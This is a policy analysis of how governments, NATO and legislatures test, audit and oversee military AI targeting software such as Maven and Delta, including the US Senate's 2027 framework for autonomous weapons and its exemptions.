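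The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires uses of AI to be lawful, follow the department's values and have proportionate controls. The Cove argues that these requirements don't yet give commanders a standard they could apply to an AI recommendation, and that Australia's published targeting doctrine doesn't either. An auditor can check whether a legal review took place, but would struggle to show that a captain had spent too little time reviewing a recommendation.

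An Australian parliamentary committee has ended the auditor-general's regular public reports on major defence projects, according to The Nightly's *Auditor General reports of major defence projects quietly axed by parliamentary committee*. The auditor-general can still audit single projects, but a regular report would be more likely to reveal that a software programme had quietly dropped a test, because it covers projects that nobody has complained about.

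The Netherlands gives its weapons reviews to an advisory committee, which the defence minister set up by order in 1978. The committee includes lawyers and military and technical staff, so at least one member should be able to question a supplier's accuracy figures. It advises the minister, who makes the decision, and outsiders rarely see its advice. The Dutch method has an advantage over a lawyer working from a file, but neither country appears to have published a review of targeting software that would let readers compare the results.

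China is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has the same treaty duty to review new weapons. It told the UN in 2021 that people should remain in control of military AI. New rules on testing military equipment took effect in 2022. They cover performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service, which on paper resembles the American sequence. No public information shows whether lawyers review China's targeting software, how often that software is wrong, or whether a tester has ever stopped a system. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which also controls their auditors. Outsiders have no way to verify China's checks, but this secrecy doesn't prove that the checks are weak, and Chinese commanders have their own reasons to want software that works.

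### Using another country's software

A buyer of military AI may have no source code, no logs and no right to test the next version. Britain's JSP 936 requires a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. It also requires the same confidence in software from outside as in software made for the Ministry of Defence. If the supplier's evidence falls short, teams may have to develop their own ways to test the software. JSP 936 also recommends checking whether foreign export controls would stop Britain from maintaining or changing the software.

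Suppose a British brigade buys the launcher model from an American company. It can still learn a lot without the source code:

- Testers can show the model several thousand pictures of local vehicles and count its mistakes. They can't tell why it makes them, or whether some of the pictures were in its training data.
- The brigade can record everything that goes into the software and comes out of it on its own computers. This captures the recommendation, but not which hidden setting produced it.
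- If the software runs on British machines, engineers can calculate a digest of its files each day and notice an unannounced update. If it runs on the supplier's machines, they have to trust the supplier.

Under NSPM-11, suppliers need government approval before they materially change AI that American agencies use. A foreign buyer needs the same protection in its own contract. It also needs notice when the US government orders a change, since a dispute between that government and a supplier could lead to the removal of a component from an ally's software too.

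The problem is harder when an officer borrows an ally's software in the middle of an operation. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has to act on recommendations from a partner's model that Australia neither built nor reviewed. In practice, it argues, the commander works to whatever standard the partner built into the tool. It suggests that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data before each approval, that a second officer approve the riskier strikes, and that staff flag recommendations from partners' models. Reading out a confidence score of 0.94 adds little if nobody present knows how often recommendations with that score are correct. The flag is the most useful measure for an auditor, because it shows which strikes to sample heavily.

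### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NCIA, the NATO agency that buys the alliance's communications and software, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 (NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025)). The contract came six months after NATO outlined its requirements, and its value is secret (Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*). Allied Command Operations planned to start using the software within 30 days after the purchase was announced in April (Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025)).

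It is unclear who tested the software before NATO bought it, and the alliance does not appear to have published a test report. American commands' heavy use of Maven was some evidence that it worked, but they had different data and users, and perhaps a different version. In August 2025 the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) in Norway trained selected staff on Maven so that it could add the software to its exercises. Exercises can reveal a lot, but these came after NATO had decided to buy the software. Janes quoted NATO's Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." The software was already installed at two headquarters by then.

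Allies that buy a system together could benefit from sharing the testing. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of missions fail takes 2,995 missions without a failure, which is too many for most headquarters. If each of NATO's 32 members ran 94 comparable missions on the same version, together they would have 3,008. The members would have to agree on what counts as a failure and share their results, including embarrassing ones. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which would be a natural place for such an agreement.

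The International Board of Auditors for NATO has the clearest right to examine the purchase. Its members come from different countries and report to the North Atlantic Council, where governments make the alliance's decisions. The board audits accounts and can also examine performance. It could ask NCIA about the contract's terms on logs and retesting, but measuring the model's errors would require specialists. America's GAO and inspectors general can examine American Maven but not NATO's copy. A national audit office can examine what its own government paid and did, but it can't simply demand the logs, because a 1952 protocol makes the archives of an allied headquarters inviolable unless the headquarters agrees to open them.

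No single parliament oversees the software, because each can question only its own government, which is one of 32 on NATO's council. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly brings together legislators from all member countries, but it can't withhold NATO's funding or compel it to produce documents. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for a European alternative to Palantir's products within two years, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Such a vote can put pressure on the Dutch government, but it can't remove Maven from the NATO headquarters at Brunssum, in the Netherlands. France has gone further and tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. A French general asked whether armies should "adopt Maven blindly", though a French system would need the same tests as Maven.

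Parliamentary committees in many NATO countries could ask their defence ministers the same questions, such as when NATO's Maven was last independently tested. The answers should match, and a minister who didn't know would have a reason to raise it at the North Atlantic Council.

### Checks on Delta during a war

Delta's developers added functions as soldiers needed them, including tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe and analyse live video. Links to NATO data standards and Polish artillery software came only after Delta was in wide use, according to CSIS. For Ukraine in 2022, waiting for a complete set of tests could easily have led to more deaths than Delta's faults did, but developing a system in this order would be alarming in a peacetime purchase.

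Soldiers are probably the most important check on these systems. They quickly notice if the map shows a drone in the wrong place, and the developers can fix it. They are much less likely to notice that the software has failed to show a launcher. People also still do much of the work in each strike. CSIS counts three to six people for a single small attack drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides to attack. But CSIS also describes software as the only way to reduce this number, and as software replaces these people, fewer are left who might recognise a civilian vehicle such as a grain lorry.

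More formal checks exist, but they cover other things. Delta has taken part in NATO's yearly exercise on exchanging data between national systems, which tests whether a target's position arrives correctly but not whether the target is real. Staff check videos of hits before units receive rewards, but this misses bad recommendations that somebody rejected. Ukraine has to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I, and its national auditor can examine the defence ministry, but no legal review, independent accuracy test or audit of Delta's recommendations appears to be public. Ukraine has good reasons to keep any such assessment secret while Russia is trying to defeat the system.

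In 2023 Ukraine's government allowed Delta's cloud servers to operate outside the country to protect them from missiles. An auditor may therefore need help from a company or government abroad to obtain the original logs.

Because fully testing each release would be unrealistic, independent analysts could instead check a small random sample of target identifications each week. If they found 20 errors in 200 identifications one week and 40 in another 200 after the next update, they would have good reason to suspect the update, and the developers could go back to the old version. Foreign users could run the same check on their own data. This would be especially valuable for Germany, which is to use Delta without Ukraine's combat data.

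### What international agreements add

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states agree to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and use methods and documentation that their own staff can audit. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, produced similar commitments. Support has weakened, with only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 backing its declaration. Neither the United States nor China backed it.

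The Geneva talks are specifically about autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states there called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, but Australia did not join them. A group of government experts had a mandate to work out the elements of an international instrument and report to a review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. That month governments decided to begin drafting rules.

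| Instrument | Legal force | Does it reach coordination software? | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | None | Yes, because it covers military AI in general | None |
| REAIM declarations | None | Yes, for the same reason | None |
| Geneva rules | Undecided | Probably, if the software selects targets and attacks without a person; probably not, if it only ranks them | None agreed so far |

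The instruments that clearly cover the brigade's ranking software are therefore not binding, and the one that might become binding could exclude it. Earlier drafts in Geneva described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components, which could include headquarters software that autonomously sends drones to attack. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating that the definition covers such software.

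Inspection would be difficult even if governments wanted it. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can take a sample from a tank and analyse it, but software inspectors might see a setting that requires a captain's approval, and an officer could switch it off after they left. Software inspectors would also need access to logs that reveal targets and sources. States could instead regularly deposit cryptographic digests of their logs and software versions with an international body, without handing over the contents. If a strike later killed civilians, investigators could use the digests to check whether the records they received were the originals. The state would still have to give them the records, and the US government did not answer the UN mission's three letters about the school in Minab.

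## How legislatures hold defence departments to account

Unlike an auditor, the US Congress can cut off a system's funding or turn a departmental policy into law. It also has more power than most parliaments. Britain's House of Commons, for example, doesn't confirm the officials who run the Ministry of Defence and rarely changes the ministry's budget.

### Six tools, roughly in order of force

Any member of Congress can send the Pentagon a question, but the Pentagon can ignore it. The House Democrats' question about Maven's role in the Minab strike, for example, still has no public answer. A hearing is harder to ignore, because witnesses have to respond in person and lying to Congress is a crime. But a witness can say that the answer is classified, and the majority party largely decides which hearings take place.

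A law can also require a report by a fixed date. In June 2026 Representative Ilhan Omar proposed an amendment under which the yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons would also assess whether human commanders remain responsible for targeting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A late report usually has no automatic consequence. Committee staff ask for it, then the chair writes a letter, and the committee may eventually withhold money.

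The yearly US defence act (NDAA) authorises spending, while separate appropriations acts provide the money. Either can withhold part of the money until the department meets a condition. The 2026 defence act withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until congressional committees received unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. A section of the Senate committee's draft for 2027 would limit funds until the department reports on the software acquisition pathway and revises how it manages that pathway.

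This pressure can take months to have any effect. The fiscal year starts in October, so an office that loses a quarter of its budget but keeps spending at its usual rate doesn't run out of money until the end of June. A report due on 1 January could be six months late before the office had to cancel any travel.

A legal duty, such as the one to assess major AI systems by January 2028, lasts until it expires or Congress repeals it. But defence acts rarely set a penalty for ignoring a duty, and courts usually refuse to hear lawsuits from individual legislators. Congress can hold a hearing, withhold money or ask GAO to investigate. Even a court ruling may change little, since the inspectors general who sued over their dismissal won but didn't get their jobs back.

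A subpoena orders someone to testify or hand over documents. A committee could use one to demand Maven's log for the Minab strike. If an official refused, the House or Senate could hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department, part of the same administration, would decide whether to prosecute. A lawsuit to enforce the subpoena could outlast the two-year Congress that issued it. Suppliers have less protection than officials, though the president's November order on contractors would involve the White House in any dispute.

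Finally, the Senate confirms senior officials, including the under secretaries who approve autonomous weapons. Senators can refuse to vote on a nominee until they get answers to their questions, but they lose much of this leverage once they confirm the nominee. The Senate draft would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would oversee the Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office houses Maven. At that official's confirmation hearing, senators could ask who directs Maven, which Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm in November.

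### The Senate committee's framework

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act that includes a legal framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The framework largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its stated policy is to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping appropriate human oversight.

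The text, available as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covers lethal autonomous weapons. It also covers AI in lethal targeting that helps to validate a target, decide whether to engage it, find and track it, or plan the attack. That should include the ranking software on the captain's screen, which Directive 3000.09 may miss. Each system would have to:

- let operators supervise it during a mission
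- let commanders or operators intervene or end its use of force at any stage
- have fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams or deceives it
- tell operators enough about its status and logic for them to understand and control it
- keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that someone can review an attack afterwards
- operate within the law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

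All of these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The first three also apply only "when appropriate given system design", a phrase that already appeared in U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). A company could design a drone that nobody can recall and then argue that a recall function was inappropriate for that design. The duty to keep records doesn't have this second exception, so it would probably be the most useful to an auditor. But it doesn't mention what the captain's screen showed or set a period for keeping the records.

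The framework would sort systems into two levels of risk. A weapon's level would depend on the danger to human life if it fails. Other AI would fall into Level 2 if it uses certain protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the AI's mission. This test suits targeting software poorly. If the brigade's software sends a drone to a grain lorry, the farmer dies but the brigade can still fight, so the programme office could put the software in Level 1, where the testing rules apply only as far as they are relevant. It would be better to rate both kinds of system by the harm they could do to people, though critics could reply that the mission test already covers this error because choosing the right target is the software's mission.

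The senior review would become law, with some important changes:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate framework |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defence secretary chooses, after consulting the vice chairman |
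| AI that supports targeting without being a weapon | Not clearly covered | Covered, if it is used for one of the listed targeting tasks |
| How long approval lasts | Until a substantial change | Three years, also covering "substantially similar" variants |

The framework would therefore require reviews of more systems, and at an earlier stage, but by fewer senior officials. Three years is also a long time for software that changes every week, allowing about 156 releases, though separate testing rules would require further tests after some changes. In the framework's favour, systems that the department approved or exempted under the old rules would need a new review unless they had a valid approval under the new ones, so old exemptions would no longer last indefinitely.

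The department would also have to set up a central repository for failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. This could help a great deal, because every other headquarters could learn of a fault that one captain noticed. But the brigade's model raises about 20 false alerts a day, and if each had to be reported, a single brigade would file about 7,300 reports a year. The department would have to decide which alerts to report individually and which to record as an error rate. Operators would also get a way to report concerns about a system without fear of reprisal.

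The framework would ban using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another statute allowed it. It would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The framework would also ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the scope of that ban depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

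Other passages could also weaken the framework. Under one, a weapon does not count as autonomous if its only relevant feature is that it steers itself, in the last part of its flight, to a class of target chosen by an operator. This might exempt a drone sent to destroy any T-72 tank, although the present directive treats such a drone as autonomous. Another exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", although the framework expressly covers targeting AI. A programme office could use this to argue that its ranking software was exempt.

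Under the third passage, courts and officials are not to read the framework as preventing the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. The framework has no formal waiver, but the department could use this passage much like one. It would not have to notify Congress, whereas it must do so when it waives the current senior review.

### The House proposals

The House Armed Services Committee's proposed guidelines for AI that influences decisions about force would cover operational planning and target development, which come before many of the tasks in the Senate framework. For example, the House text clearly covers software that searches satellite pictures for new places to attack, while the Senate text might cover it only once someone starts to validate a target. But the Senate framework has firmer duties on records, incidents and approval. Combining the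 House's scope with the Senate's duties would be better than adopting either text alone.

Representatives from both parties proposed a stricter rule in July. Their bill would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For five years, commanders or operators would also have to verify each target with a second source. Missile defence would be exempt.

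The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) requires this source or data to be "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". In the brigade's case, a fresh report from the patrol would be a good second source. But an analyst's note based on the same drone video or an old target record written by a person might also qualify. The rule might not have prevented the strike in Minab, where the record was years out of date. It should also require the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

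U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *HALO Act* (2026) would cover semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to create, rank or recommend targets, and would require named, accountable individuals for each system. This would help auditors identify the official responsible for a model before anything went wrong.

### What survived in the December text

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. A day later, senators withdrew a motion to take up their committee's bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Negotiators therefore worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, as the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) explained when it released the negotiated text on 8 December.

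On 9 December, both chambers still had to pass the negotiated text of the NDAA for 2027, and the president had to sign it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version, with some differences still to settle.

| Proposal | Status in the December text |
|---|---|
| Senate framework for autonomous weapons and AI | Untraced |
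| House guidelines for planning and targeting software | Untraced |
| Senate option to create a robotics command | Untraced |
| Pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems | Included |
| Plan and report on drone-centred reconnaissance units and autonomous capabilities | Included |
| Senate proposal to rename the department the Department of War | Left out |
| Limits on the war with Iran | Left out |

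A proposal marked "untraced" may still be in the final bill. None of the first three appears in the contents of the titles on procurement and research, but the Senate had put its framework and the robotics command in later titles. They could appear there as new sections 4577 and 167a of title 10 of the US Code, or in similar wording under other numbers. The sections on testing survived. The last two rows come from The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Leaving out the limits on the war doesn't affect the duty to review targeting software.

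### Is a law better than a policy?

Supporters of a law worry that nobody will be responsible when AI kills civilians. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to fears of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Distrust between Congress and the Pentagon has also grown. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements over the Iran war and the dismissal of military leaders.

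Opponents worry that detailed rules would slow the United States down while its rivals improve their software. Bill Bender, a retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities. The Senate framework could also add considerable work. If it covered 50 of the more than 200 AI activities on the list that GAO used, one under secretary's office could start with 50 reviews.

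Soldiers could die because of delays, but Congress passes a defence act every year and could correct a bad rule in the next one. It could also have the department first review the software most likely to kill people, and allow more time for other systems.

The department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote, which is a strong reason to put the basic duties into law. Others think the existing policy is enough, since the directive already requires human judgment, testing and legal review.

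A law can also be weaker than the policy it replaces, as parts of the Senate framework would be. Congress would do better to require a few things an auditor can check, such as complete logs, prompt incident reports and a named approver, and leave technical thresholds to a policy the department can update.

### Who buys, tests, uses and reviews

These duties also have to apply to particular officials, and the department is reorganising its work on drones. It has a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the defence secretary, and it is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The target date for the command to start work is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported by DefenseScoop. The department plans to give the command its own buying powers.

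The Senate draft would permit a similar organisation, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary* presents this as a way to encourage the department to adopt "the future of warfare". The draft sets out this command's powers in detail:

| Arrangement | Buys | Tests | Uses | Reviews autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service programme | Programme office | Service testers, with DOT&E overseeing major programmes | Combatant commands | Three senior officials |
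| Portfolio manager | The manager, within an assigned portfolio | Presumably the same testers | Combatant commands | The same three officials |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | The command, within limits still to be confirmed | Unclear | Unclear | The same three officials, unless the rules change |
| Senate's robotics command | The commander, within limits, alongside the services | The commander, with DOT&E overseeing the programmes on its list | Mainly other combatant commands | One under secretary, or someone the defence secretary chooses |

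The portfolio manager gives Congress one person to question about drones that several services would otherwise buy separately. The manager's direct access to the defence secretary also speeds up decisions. But if a tester or an under secretary objects to a purchase, the manager can immediately appeal to the secretary, who may already have promised to deliver the drones quickly. An auditor should therefore look for written objections and check how the secretary answered them.

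Under the Senate draft, the robotics commander could buy equipment and would also be the main operational tester for all programmes involving robotic and autonomous systems, two jobs that are usually separate. The command would write requirements too, so its staff could decide what a drone had to do, buy it and judge whether it worked. A committee staff member described the testing and buying powers to reporters as "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

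The buying limit is $20 million per contract for experiments, prototypes and first fielding. The commander could still sign five contracts for $19 million each, and the limit doesn't apply to purchases from catalogues with prices agreed in advance. The draft explicitly includes command-and-control software, so the commander could buy the brigade's coordination software as well as its drones.

There are good reasons to give commanders some buying power. They know what their troops need, and early experiments work better when the buyer and the tester talk every day. There is also precedent, since Special Operations Command has long bought its own specialised equipment. But a commander who has chosen a product and promised it to the troops has a reason to excuse its faults. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) would still oversee the programmes on its shortened oversight list. For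 any other programme, Congress should require a tester whose career doesn't depend on the commander.

The Senate framework could allow a worse conflict of interest, because it lets the defence secretary choose someone other than the under secretary to carry out the senior review and doesn't exclude the robotics commander. In principle, that commander could buy a weapon, test it and approve it for use, and could also use it in combat if the secretary gave them control of an operation. Adding one sentence to the framework could prevent this by barring anyone who bought or tested a system from approving it.

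Maven has a similar problem. In August 2025 the Pentagon put the office that houses it under the under secretary for research and engineering, who would also be the main reviewer under the Senate framework. Another part of the Senate draft would separate the two roles by moving the office to the new under secretary for cyber. An auditor should check whether both provisions became law, because the framework alone could leave the under secretary for research and engineering reviewing a system they are responsible for.

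Reorganisation can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. The Senate draft asks the Navy to plan for a single official in charge of most of its unmanned systems, and the Air Force to do the same for its smaller drones. With the portfolio manager and a new commander, at least four people could then share responsibility for drones. If the brigade's software sent a drone to the wrong truck, each could say another was in charge of that part of the system.

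The president can establish a combatant command through the defence secretary and notify Congress without seeking its approval. But the new command needs money from Congress, and the Senate has to confirm its commander if the post carries three or four stars. Congress would also have to pass a law to give the commander the legal test role described in the Senate draft. The secretary can delegate some existing buying powers without new legislation, so the committees should ask for the delegation memo before they approve the command's first budget.
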